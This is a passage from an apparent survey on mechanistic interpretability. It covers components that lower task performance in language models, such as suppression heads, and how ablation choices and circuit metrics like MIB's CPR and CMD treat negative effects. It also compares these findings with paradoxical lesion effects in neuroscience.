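In the first two rows, a head that lowered task performance begins to raise it, with the prompts, metric and kind of intervention unchanged. Neuron 7088 in Gemma, the counterweight described in the previous section, reverses similarly.

Copy suppression explains part of the change in head 10.7. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to 10.7 and 11.10 suppressing less. But having less to suppress should only raise the effect towards zero, and the effect became positive. The head might switch to attending to "John" and suppress that instead, though the change of sign isn't enough to establish this. McDougall and colleagues also found that 10.7's attention depends slightly more on parts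 of the name movers' output that do not directly promote "Mary", so their account of what triggers the head is incomplete.

Head 10.7 therefore fits two of the readings. The network has such a head because suppression is useful, and the sign of the head's effect on a particular prompt depends on the name movers.

The rest of the network also changes during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks IOI performance across checkpoints of several Pythia models. Early in training, the models scored below chance because they preferred the repeated name. Pythia-160M's accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000, then rose to almost 100%. Loss on general text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

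Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to select heads at the low point that were making the answer worse. On other prompts, they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.80, so the heads' joint effect was −0.80. When they changed the name that the heads read at the first mention of the subject, the heads began to support the new name, which is good evidence that these heads copy names.

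Head 8.9, which later does most to suppress the repeated name, was nearly inactive at that point. It gave the second mention of the name less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained weights of this one head into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. So part of the early failure came from copying that no other head was yet correcting.

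They also replaced the whole residual stream at the second mention of the name in layers 3 to 5. The effect of this replacement was −0.95 at the low point and +4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length gave almost identical results, −0.92 and +4.13, so the reversal doesn't depend on which name they inserted.

The early copying heads may be useful on ordinary text, but the falling loss doesn't show it, because other parts of the model were improving at the same time. Copying appears before suppression, which fits the theory that suppression develops to correct crude copying. McDougall and colleagues had suggested testing that theory on partly trained models. Dahiya and Blondin say they don't know why copying comes first.

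Suppression can help or hurt performance, even within a single task. On indirect object identification (IOI), the suppressing head in Pythia improves performance because it lowers the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small mostly lowers the logit of the correct name, which hurts performance.

### Interference that helps nothing

Plain interference is the hardest interpretation to establish, because it requires showing that no task benefits from the component. If a component made every prediction worse, training could lower the loss by shrinking its output, so large interference should not last.

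The best candidate for a component that lowers performance has a very small effect. Each token's embedding normally stays in GPT-2 small's residual stream through every layer. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted it after the first MLP, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044. Useful suppression can't explain this improvement, because it was measured on ordinary text. The first layer needs the embedding, which is probably why training didn't shrink it. Some kinds of prediction could still have got worse, since the loss is an average over all the text.

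*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tests 15 models on a task in which a model reads a series of letters and judges whether the current one matches the letter a fixed number of steps back. When the experimenters removed information about interfering letters, false alarms fell from about 0.2–0.3 to about 0.1, while the models still recognised nearly as many real matches. Completely removing this information raised a standard measure of how well a model separates matches from non-matches by a median of 0.46. The experimenters also ran the right kind of control, removing a random part of the activations of the same size, which changed the score by −0.03. Removing the target letter lowered it by 1.54.

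The gain therefore came from removing that specific content, not from disturbing the network. But a model that had to repeat the whole series would need those other letters, so the effect seems closer to a conflict between the two tasks than to plain interference.

In other cases nobody knows the cause. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a small number of heads in a 15-billion-parameter code model helped it complete up to 271 more lines correctly. The paper suggests that competing circuits were using the same resources, but says this needs more research. Gains came from zeroing heads with the most positive attribution scores as well as those with the most negative, so the sign of the score didn't predict the sign of the effect.

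### Signs that come from the intervention

Earlier sections described two artefacts. Random noise made duplicate-token head 0.10 in GPT-2 small look harmful, and the measured effect of a head in Gemma-2-2B changed sign when the researcher used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a reason to expect such artefacts. A standard ablation removes a different amount of signal on each prompt and sometimes reverses the signal.

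This table from Wang's results shows accuracy on the divisibility rules after removing the writers, the heads that support the right answer.

| Model | Intact | Writers set to zero | Writers set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 54.6 | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.2 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

The writers in the 1B model have an effect on accuracy of +23.4 points under zero ablation and −8.8 points under mean ablation. Their effect is positive under both kinds of ablation on Wang's other metric, the difference in log-probability between the two labels. A researcher who used only accuracy and mean ablation would have classified the writers as harmful.

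Unequal label frequencies may explain much of this. If all number pairs and all four divisors are equally likely, the sum is not divisible in about 71% of cases. A model that always answered "not divisible" would then score 71%, and one that always answered "divisible" would score 29%. The 1B model's scores after the two ablations, 63.4% and 31.2%, are not far from these. Zero ablation may have pushed the model towards one label and mean ablation towards the other, and these shifts may have had little to do with how well it could still work out the rule.

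The same concern applies to the gains from removing cancellers. Under mean ablation, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points, and the gain disappeared in one of six settings. Log-probability still improved in all six, which makes the cancellers' negative effect more credible than the accuracy figures alone would. Prompts with equal numbers of each label would be a better test.

Nguyen and colleagues used only zero ablation to obtain their twelve gains. Zeroing a head also removes any part of its output that never varies, such as a constant bias towards "yes". On yes/no questions, removing that bias could raise accuracy even if the head had nothing to do with understanding the passage. Mean ablation would leave the bias in place, so a gain that also appeared under mean ablation would be better evidence that the head was interfering with the task itself. Testing on new examples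 rules out overfitting to the search set but not this problem, because a constant bias would affect the new examples too.

The choice of replacement value also changes how heads rank by the size of their effects. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of intact GPT-2 small by ablating them one at a time. The chance that a published backup name mover ranked above another head was 60% with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with mean ablation. These figures don't measure changes of sign, but heads with effects near zero can easily change sign if the replacement value matters this much.

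### Whether a negative component belongs to the capability

Whether a head like 10.7 is part of a capability depends on which tasks the capability includes. The head isn't responsible for the model's success on standard IOI prompts, because the model does better without it. But if the capability is predicting text in which words recur, the head is as much a part of it as any other helpful component, since its average effect on such text is positive.

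On IOI prompts, the right answer is always the name that appears once, so more confidence in that name could only lower the loss. Hedging helps on other text, where copying is often a mistake.

Head 10.7 still belongs in an explanation of how GPT-2 small answers an IOI prompt. It responds to what the name movers write, and removing it raises the logit difference by about 1.25, so an explanation without it would predict a more confident model than the real one. Wang and colleagues were right to include it in their circuit if the circuit is meant to describe the model's behaviour, rather than list only the components that make the model succeed. Circuit metrics differ in which of these two aims they reward (see "How rankings and circuit metrics treat the sign of an effect").

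The case for counting head 11.4 in Pythia-410M as part of the capability of giving antonyms is weak, and there is no case for counting it as part of the capability of following the two kinds of rule. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small is harder to classify because it lowers performance on IOI in the intact network but raises it once the name movers are removed. It is therefore part of the network's backup mechanism, but not of the mechanism that normally produces the answer.

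It is still unclear whether the heads that Nguyen and colleagues removed belong to any capability. If the heads serve another task, removing them would improve one capability but damage another. If they only add a constant push towards some answers, they may not belong to any capability, and removing them is closer to correcting a bias. For an engineer who wants SmolLM3 to do better arithmetic, the difference might matter only when the model is also used for other tasks.

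## How rankings and circuit metrics treat the sign of an effect

Researchers usually end a localisation study by ranking components by their effects or attribution scores and keeping the ones at the top. When some effects are negative, they can rank by signed value, from most helpful to most harmful, or by magnitude. The two rankings can place the same component at opposite ends. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising results for IOI, negative name mover 10.7 ranks last of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by signed value and first by magnitude.

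### Two maps from the same effects

Suppose a network has five components whose effects add, and its performance is zero without any of them.

| Effect | Rank by signed value | Rank by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | 2 | 3 |
| +1 | 3 | tied for 4 |
| −1 | 4 | tied for 4 |
| −3 | 5 | 2 |

The whole network's performance is 3. On their own, the top three parts by signed value (+4, +2 and +1) reach 7, while the top three by magnitude (+4, −3 and +2) reach 3, the same as the whole network. The signed ranking is better for finding the parts that do the task, but anyone who took its top three as a description of the network would expect more than twice its actual performance.

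### Effects that average to zero

A sixth component could add 4 to performance on half the prompts and subtract 4 on the other half. Its average effect would be zero, so it would rank last by magnitude. Performance would be 7 on the first half and −1 on the second. If performance is a logit difference, this component makes the network answer the second half incorrectly. Removing it would raise accuracy from 50% to 100% and leave the average logit difference at 3.

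Standard practice can hide such components. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the usual procedure as averaging each connection's score over all the prompts and then taking the absolute value. Taking absolute values before averaging would give the sixth component a score of 4, tied for the highest. But it would also give a positive score to a component with no effect if the estimates for single prompts were noisy.

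To see how much circuits vary between prompts, Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups, so an average over both could describe a circuit the model doesn't use on any prompt. These comparisons used absolute scores, so they don't show how often a component's effect changes sign.

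A magnitude ranking can also be wrong on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, the basis of EAP-IG, can rank components in the wrong order even when their contributions simply add. The method weights every step between the corrupted and clean inputs equally, even though a component's activation may change more in some steps than in others. Their alternative weights each step by how much the activation changes, which preserves the correct order in the additive case.

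### Two metrics for two questions

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which compares methods for finding circuits. They point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help a model perform a task, while others wanted every component with a strong effect, whether it helps or hurts. Some studies selected components for one goal and evaluated them for the other.

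MIB has a metric for each goal, and both start from the same ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that performs like the full network has $f = 1$, and one that outperforms it has $f > 1$. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and plot it against the share $k$ of connections kept. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

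$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Mueller and colleagues use CPR to identify what performs the task. A higher CPR is better, and they build the circuits by adding connections in order of signed score. To identify what explains the model's behaviour, they use CMD, for which zero is best, and add connections in order of the score's magnitude.

The five-component network shows why the ranking has to suit the metric. The table gives $f$ for each circuit size, with +1 ranked before −1 when they tie.

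| Components kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by signed value | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Ranked by magnitude | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Averaging over the five sizes approximates each metric. The signed ranking has the better CPR (1.73 against 1.00), and the magnitude ranking has the better CMD (0.27 against 0.73).

On real models the two metrics also give very different impressions of the same methods. These are some of MIB's results for GPT-2 small on IOI:

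| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Activation patching of every connection | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| A mask trained to match the full model | 0.97 | 0.03 |

CMD is nearly the same for the four real methods, while CPR ranges from 0.97 to 2.30. The trained mask has the lowest CPR of the four because its training rewards matching the full model, which doesn't push it to leave out components that hurt performance. In Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG reaches a CPR of 3.20 on IOI, which means its circuits score more than three times as high as the full model, averaged over all circuit sizes. These circuits are good at picking the right name, but they match Gemma's confidence in that name poorly.

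Both metrics provide too little information about small circuits to support a localisation claim, because circuits with more than half of the connections cover half of the horizontal axis, while those with 1% or less cover only a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits achieved nothing with up to half the connections would still get a CPR of 0.25 from its larger circuits, the same as random scores get.

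### The objection to CMD

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components. A method that detects a strongly negative component gives it a high absolute score, so the component enters the circuit early, lowers $f$, and can move $f$ further from 1. They consider the metric flawed and report their CMD results only for transparency.

Whether this happens depends on how the positive and negative effects are distributed. In the five-component network, a method that wrongly scored the −3 component as zero would add it last, and the positive components would overshoot without it. The method's rough CMD would be at least 0.60, compared with 0.27 for a method with correct scores, so detecting the negative component improves CMD in this network.

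But suppose that six components have effects of +1 and a seventh has an effect of −3, so the network's performance is still 3. A method with correct scores adds the −3 component first, so $f$ starts at −1 and reaches 1 only when every component has been added. Its rough CMD is 1.00, while a method that missed the negative component would get 0.43. So the objection holds when many components help a little and a few hurt a lot, as could easily happen with a distributed capability.

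Part of this problem comes from the ranking rule, not CMD itself. MIB also accepts ready-made circuits, so a method can use the signs to decide which components to combine. But that would not solve the more basic problem that CMD compares only one number. Any three of the +1 components together perform at 3, so they match the full network's performance exactly while leaving out the component with the largest effect. A low CMD therefore doesn't establish that a circuit contains every component with a strong effect, although Mueller and colleagues set that goal for it.

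CMD also can't test whether a method gets the signs right, because reversing every sign in a list of scores leaves the magnitude ranking, and therefore CMD, unchanged. Edin and colleagues suggest that their method, GIM, may beat EAP-IG on CPR but not on CMD because it is better at telling positive components from negative ones. They didn't test this by comparing the estimated signs with those from real interventions.

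### Signs that change between samples

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task in which teams tried to improve on MIB's results. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of data from the same task and checked whether each connection kept its sign. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of connections scored positive on some samples and negative on others. The share was 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions about object colours.

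These figures exclude only connections whose average score was below 0.000001 in size, so many of the unstable connections may have effects too small for the sign to matter. But every score was an average over many prompts, and signs probably change more often between individual prompts, as with the sixth component in the example.

Nikankin and colleagues tried removing unstable connections before building the circuit. They recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the data and kept a connection only if the 95% confidence interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of zero. This filter is more lenient than a 95% interval should be. The spread between resamples already measures the uncertainty of a score, but they divided it by the square root of ten, making the interval about a third of the correct width.

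The table shows the results on the validation data, before and after filtering.

| Model and task | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 → 3.19 | 0.041 → 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 → 2.62 | 0.025 → 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 → 5.61 | 0.056 → 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 → 1.25 | 0.140 → 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 → 1.91 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
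| Gemma-2, school science questions | 1.92 → 1.98 | 0.042 → 0.049 |

CPR improved in all six cases, but CMD got worse in four, two of them severely. The unstable connections may be noise if the goal is to find the parts that reliably help, but the circuit seems to behave like the model only when it includes some of them.

Their other change addresses the problem Edin and colleagues identified. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that ranking by magnitude can select too many negative connections, so they first fill a fixed share of the circuit, called the positive-negative ratio, with the connections that have the highest positive scores, and then fill the rest by magnitude. A ratio of 0 gives the ordinary magnitude ranking, and a ratio of 1 gives the signed ranking until the positive connections run out.

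On its own, this change improved CMD in three of the six validation cases. Together with a better search for connected circuits, it slightly improved four of six results on the public test data. For GPT-2 on IOI, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The best ratio differed between models and tasks, so Nikankin and colleagues tuned it separately for each. The proportion of negative connections in such a circuit therefore depends partly on tuning and does not measure the proportion of the network that works against the task.

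Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the combined method also did well on most of the private test data. They suggest that mixing positive and high-magnitude connections, and dropping inconsistent ones, may act as regularisation. But the method isn't dependable yet, since its CMD with Llama-3.1 on multiple choice was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

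### Ties and the comparison of circuits

Ignoring signs can also create ties. In the five-component network, the effects +1 and −1 have the same magnitude, so a circuit of the top four components by magnitude could include either one. Its performance is 4 with the +1 component and 2 with the −1 component.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that ties can decide a study's conclusion. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs written for the proof checker Lean. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, to see whether the two used the same attention heads. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit, and they measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

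The overlap of 0.666 between the two models is weak evidence of a shared circuit because it depends on how ties were broken. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the procedure ranked tied heads in numerical order, which favors the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

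Other conclusions from the same circuits were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models with three training histories, and the order of the models' circuit sizes stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. Their ablation result is also much better evidence for a localisation claim than overlap between two lists of components. They removed the components that appeared in a circuit for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the corresponding single rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed at 99.5% or above.

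Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the threshold, how they broke ties, and a random baseline. The random baseline is necessary but may be easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits ranks above all 100 random sets of connections of its own size.

### What to report with a signed effect

A signed effect is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the metric, the replacement value and the spread across prompts. The task includes both the question the model has to answer and the corrupted prompt, which limits what patching can detect. The metric should come with its unit and sign convention.

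The replacement value can change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They checked whether the circuit with better faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, also gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. On the Greater-Than task, they checked instead whether the completed year was valid. Among circuits from four automated methods, the one with better faithfulness did worse on these checks in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

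Geng and colleagues also made small and large changes to published circuits and scored the results with different replacement values. On Greater-Than, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros. The comparison is somewhat biased against zeros and averages, because the researchers always used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was worse. Even so, faithfulness did no better than chance under zero ablation, which is a strong reason to state the replacement value.

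The standard deviation and the share of prompts with a positive effect are the most useful measures of spread, given separately for each template if the prompts use several. For single prompts, effects in raw units are safer than ratios such as $f$. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor faithfulness on individual prompts is often an artifact of the ratio, since it tends to occur where the model's own response is small. If changing the prompt moves the model's logit difference by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.5, $f$ is 5, although the two changes differ by only 0.4.

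An average effect of zero is correct for the sixth component in the example, but it isn't useful. If a report instead gave the effect on logit difference as +4 for half the prompts and −4 for the other half, and stated the replacement value, readers could see that the component matters and look for what distinguishes the two halves.

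## How neuroscience treats lesions that improve performance

Long before anyone ablated an artificial neural network, neurologists used the effects of brain damage to infer what brain regions do. Since the 1960s, they have also had to explain lesions that improve performance.

### From deficit to function

Lesion inference means working out what a brain region does from the impairments that follow damage to it. If damage to region $a$ impairs reading, researchers conclude that reading requires region $a$. If the same damage leaves face recognition intact, they have a dissociation between the two abilities. A double dissociation adds a second region, $b$, where damage impairs face recognition but not reading. Researchers usually conclude from this that the two functions are independent and that each relies on its own region. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference experiments in animals,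 describes the study of patients with brain lesions as one of the oldest ways to link a region causally to a function.

A single dissociation might appear only because reading is the harder task, so that damage almost anywhere would impair it first. The second region helps rule this out. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) argue that double dissociations can still mislead, because functions emerge from interactions between regions and each lesion tests only one region. Strictly, they say, researchers would have to test every combination of intact and damaged regions.

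Inferring the location of damage from a symptom is even riskier. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) gives the example of Broca's area, where damage causes difficulty in producing speech. Some researchers then assumed that patients with this difficulty had damage in Broca's area. But speech depends on a distributed system, so the symptom only shows that some part of the system has failed. Similarly, surgeons stimulate the cortex before an operation to find areas they should spare, but sparing an area where stimulation disrupts speech doesn't guarantee that speech will survive the removal of other areas.

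Lesioning a machine whose workings are fully understood is a harsher test of the method. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, recount how Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Disabling some transistors stopped particular games, so a researcher could have called them the transistors for those games. Jonas and Kording called this picture "grossly misleading" because transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. Premise 3, that a large effect marks the place of the capability, clearly fails here, even though they tested every component.

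### Second lesions that restore function

In 1966 James Sprague described cats that had lost the visual cortex on one side of the brain. After damage on the right, for example, a cat stopped responding to things on its left. Sprague then removed the left superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct gaze and attention, and the cat began responding to that side again. *Seeing without a Scene* (2024) reports that cutting the connection between the two colliculi also worked. The recovery, now called the Sprague effect, was only partial, according to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*.

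The usual explanation is release from inhibition. Each colliculus inhibits the other, and the cortex on each side normally supports its own colliculus. After damage to the right cortex, the right colliculus loses this support while the left one keeps suppressing it. Removing the left colliculus frees the right one to respond. Cutting the connection between the colliculi also helps, and it leaves both in place, so the benefit seems to come from stopping a signal between them.

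A similar account applies to the brain's two hemispheres. People with damage to the right hemisphere often fail to notice things on their left, a condition called neglect. *Visuospatial Neglect* attributes to Marcel Kinsbourne a rivalry model in which the hemispheres inhibit each other and compete to direct attention, so damage to one leaves the other overactive.

The rivalry model predicts that damage to both sides of the brain can do less harm than damage to one. Researchers have tested this in cats by cooling part of the parietal cortex, which switches it off temporarily. *Application of Parallel Factor Analysis (PARAFAC) to electrophysiological data* reports that cooling one side causes neglect of the opposite side of space, and that cooling both sides reverses it. Switching off more cortex could not have helped if the cats had been blind on the neglected side.

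In one human case, a patient developed neglect after a right-hemisphere stroke and lost the symptoms after a second stroke in the left frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements. Spontaneous recovery is hard to rule out in a single patient. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) describes better-controlled evidence from magnetic stimulation, which can briefly disrupt a small area of a healthy brain. Disrupting one side improved some aspects of spatial attention, as the rivalry model predicts.

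Neurologists call improvement after brain damage paradoxical functional facilitation. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues distinguish restorative facilitation, which brings an impaired ability back towards normal, from enhancing facilitation, in which a patient outperforms healthy people. The Sprague effect is restorative. Patients with damage to the lateral frontal lobe showed enhancing facilitation on a puzzle that involves rearranging matchsticks. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that 82% of them solved one difficult version, compared with 43% of healthy people. The damage may have weakened habits of thought that usually get in the way of the solution but are presumably useful elsewhere.

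### Release from inhibition or renewed learning

A double lesion can also count against the inhibition account, as Katz, Yu and Krauzlis found in macaques (*Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, 2026). The monkeys' colliculus receives some signals directly from the eye and others through the thalamus and visual cortex. Katz and colleagues switched off the thalamic relay on one side and recorded 115 visually responsive neurons in the colliculus on that side. The neurons' average response to images fell by 98%, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second, while activity linked to eye movements hardly changed.

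The direct signals from the eye might have been too weak to drive these neurons, or the opposite colliculus might have been suppressing them. To separate the two explanations, Katz and colleagues also switched off the matching part of the opposite colliculus. The visual responses of 31 neurons did not return, so suppression by that area can't explain the loss.

This doesn't refute Sprague's result, because Katz and colleagues measured neurons' responses during temporary inactivation in monkeys, whereas Sprague observed the behaviour of cats with permanent damage. But it does mean that researchers can't assume release from inhibition whenever two sides of the brain interact.

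Recovery can also come from learning. In *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, animals with damage to the visual cortex regained vision on their blind side without a second lesion, after training with combined sights and sounds. When identical stimuli appeared on both sides, two of the three animals preferred the side that had been blind.

*Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulation to show how a second lesion could itself promote learning. The model's task is to repeat a spoken word. The first lesion, at the start, makes the link between sounds and words less reliable. The second, at trial 20, weakens the model's predictions about what comes next.

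| Lesions | Correct responses after 100 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| First only | 62% |
| First, then a mild second | 84.5% |
| First, then a severe second | 34% |

With slightly weaker expectations, the model learns more from its input and partly repairs the first lesion. After the severe lesion, it keeps repeating the wrong word and learns from those errors instead.

Sajid and colleagues present this as an illustration of a possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the recorded cases. Release from inhibition should help almost immediately, while learning takes many trials. The cooling experiments fit release better because researchers can switch the effect on and off without giving the animals time to relearn.

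### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied paradoxical lesions in an artificial network small enough for them to trace the cause. The network played the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots descending aliens and avoids their fire. A separate network compressed each frame of the game into six numbers. The player network had 19 nodes and 51 connections, with 12 inputs for the numbers from two frames and six outputs for the six possible actions.

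An evolutionary algorithm chose the network's wiring and weights. The network was a weak player, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. But its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag replaced its inputs with noise and to 129 when they shuffled its weights, so it had learned something about the game.

The researchers lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing any signal, and a node by cutting all its connections. Each network with a single lesion played 8,192 games. They then lesioned about 70,000 combinations of components and calculated each component's Shapley value, its average contribution across combinations (see "Why effects measured one at a time do not add up"). Input nodes have negative numbers, so the minus sign in "node −4" does not indicate the direction of its effect.

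| Component | Removed alone | Average over combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 4 and −5 | Score rises | Not identified as harmful |
| Node −4 | Not identified as harmful | Harmful |
| Node 0 | Almost no effect | The most helpful node |
| Connection from node 0 to itself | The largest drop in score | The most helpful connection |
| Connection from node −4 to node 0 | Almost no effect | Harmful |

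The two methods differ on which nodes are harmful. Removing node 0 and all 11 of its connections did no harm, but cutting just one of them, the loop from the node to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion.

The explanation is that node 0 is the output for taking no action. Node −4 pushes its activity up, and the loop pushes it back down. Without the loop, node 0 becomes so active that it often wins the competition with the other outputs, and the network stops playing. Cutting the input from node −4 prevents this. If performance is 1 when the network plays normally and 0 when it freezes, the four possible states are:

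| Input from node −4 | Loop | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 0 |
| Cut | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Cutting the loop causes a deficit, and cutting the input as well reverses it, which is a Sprague effect. Removing node 0 cuts both connections at once, so it causes no deficit.

The input's negative score follows from the same table. When both connections are cut, restoring the input first lowers performance by 1, and then restoring the loop raises it by 1. In the other order, neither step changes performance. Averaged over the two orders, the input contributes −0.5 and the loop contributes +0.5.

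The input's negative score thus comes entirely from cases where the loop is missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe node −4 as disruptive to the intact network, but this seems wrong, because they also found that cutting only its connection to node 0 made little difference. The connection is harmful only when the network has lost its loop, so cutting it in the intact network would probably not improve the score.

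Removing node 4 improved the score, but cutting its connection from node −1 was among the most damaging single lesions. This is possibly because node 4 is an output, and cutting an output's connections leaves it at a constant level set by its bias. Removing node 4 may therefore be more like holding its output constant than like removing an action.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the nodes' activities. The size of this change was unrelated to the Shapley values, but it tended to be largest for the lesions that lowered the score most. That appeared to support the single-lesion ranking, but both measurements came from the same single lesions, so both could miss the interaction.

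Fakhar and Hilgetag also searched all pairs of connections for Sprague effects and found several besides the one above. The number is uncertain because they used only 100 sampled orderings for this analysis and considered only pairs whose interaction exceeded a threshold they call arbitrary.

It was inefficient for evolution to add a loop that cancels the input, since it could simply have removed the input. This resembles the theory that suppressing heads in GPT-2 small developed to correct crude copying by earlier heads. The 19-node network's weights stayed fixed throughout the experiments, and it had no separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, so a Sprague effect requires neither learning nor specialised inhibitory neurons. However, one small network is little evidence of how common the effect is in larger ones.

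A similar effect occurs in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Removing the published circuit reduces the logit difference, and then removing all the other heads as well recovers about a fifth of the loss, at least when the inserted activations come from corrupted prompts (see "Why effects measured one at a time do not add up").

### Lesions that nobody chose

Researchers who study strokes can't choose which combinations of regions are damaged. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so neighbouring regions are often damaged together. Lesion-symptom mapping usually tests each small volume of the brain separately, by comparing patients with and without damage there. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that this can assign a function to the wrong region, because a region may appear important only because damage to it tends to accompany damage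 elsewhere.

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) measured how serious the problem is. They used real lesions from 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented functions that each depended on one or two of those areas. Because they knew which areas each function depended on, they could check whether each method identified the right ones.

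Two of the methods test each area separately. Lesion-symptom correlation relates the amount of damage in each area to performance, and lesion-symptom mapping compares the performance of patients with and without damage there. The other two consider all the areas together. Multi-area pattern prediction measures how much worse a trained model predicts performance without information about an area, and the last method estimates Shapley values. The table shows the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as contributing or not.

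| Method | One area, all-or-nothing | Two rival areas, all-or-nothing | Two rival areas, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion-symptom correlation | 33 | 41 | 23 |
| Lesion-symptom mapping | 48 | 47 | 45 |
| Multi-area pattern prediction | 100 | 95 | 79 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 95 | 94 |

Adjusting for the total size of each patient's lesion raised the accuracy of lesion-symptom mapping from 48% to 71% in the first column, still well below the other two methods. Those two methods were only 52% and 64% accurate when two areas made graded contributions and could partly replace each other. Zavaglia and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 13 methods that found no clear advantage in considering areas together.

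The case with two rival areas most closely resembles the Sprague effect. In its all-or-nothing version, performance is normal when both areas are intact or both are damaged, and impaired when only one is damaged. The high accuracy of Shapley values here is surprising because the exact value for each area is zero. Starting from a brain with both areas damaged, restoring the first lowers performance from 1 to 0, and restoring the second raises it back to 1. Each area is equally likely to be restored first, so its contributions of −1 and +1 average to zero.

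With complete data, the method would therefore treat both areas as irrelevant. It probably succeeded because estimates from a limited set of patients are rarely exactly zero, and even a small value could count as a detection. The test also checked only which areas a method found, so it provides no evidence that the signs were right.

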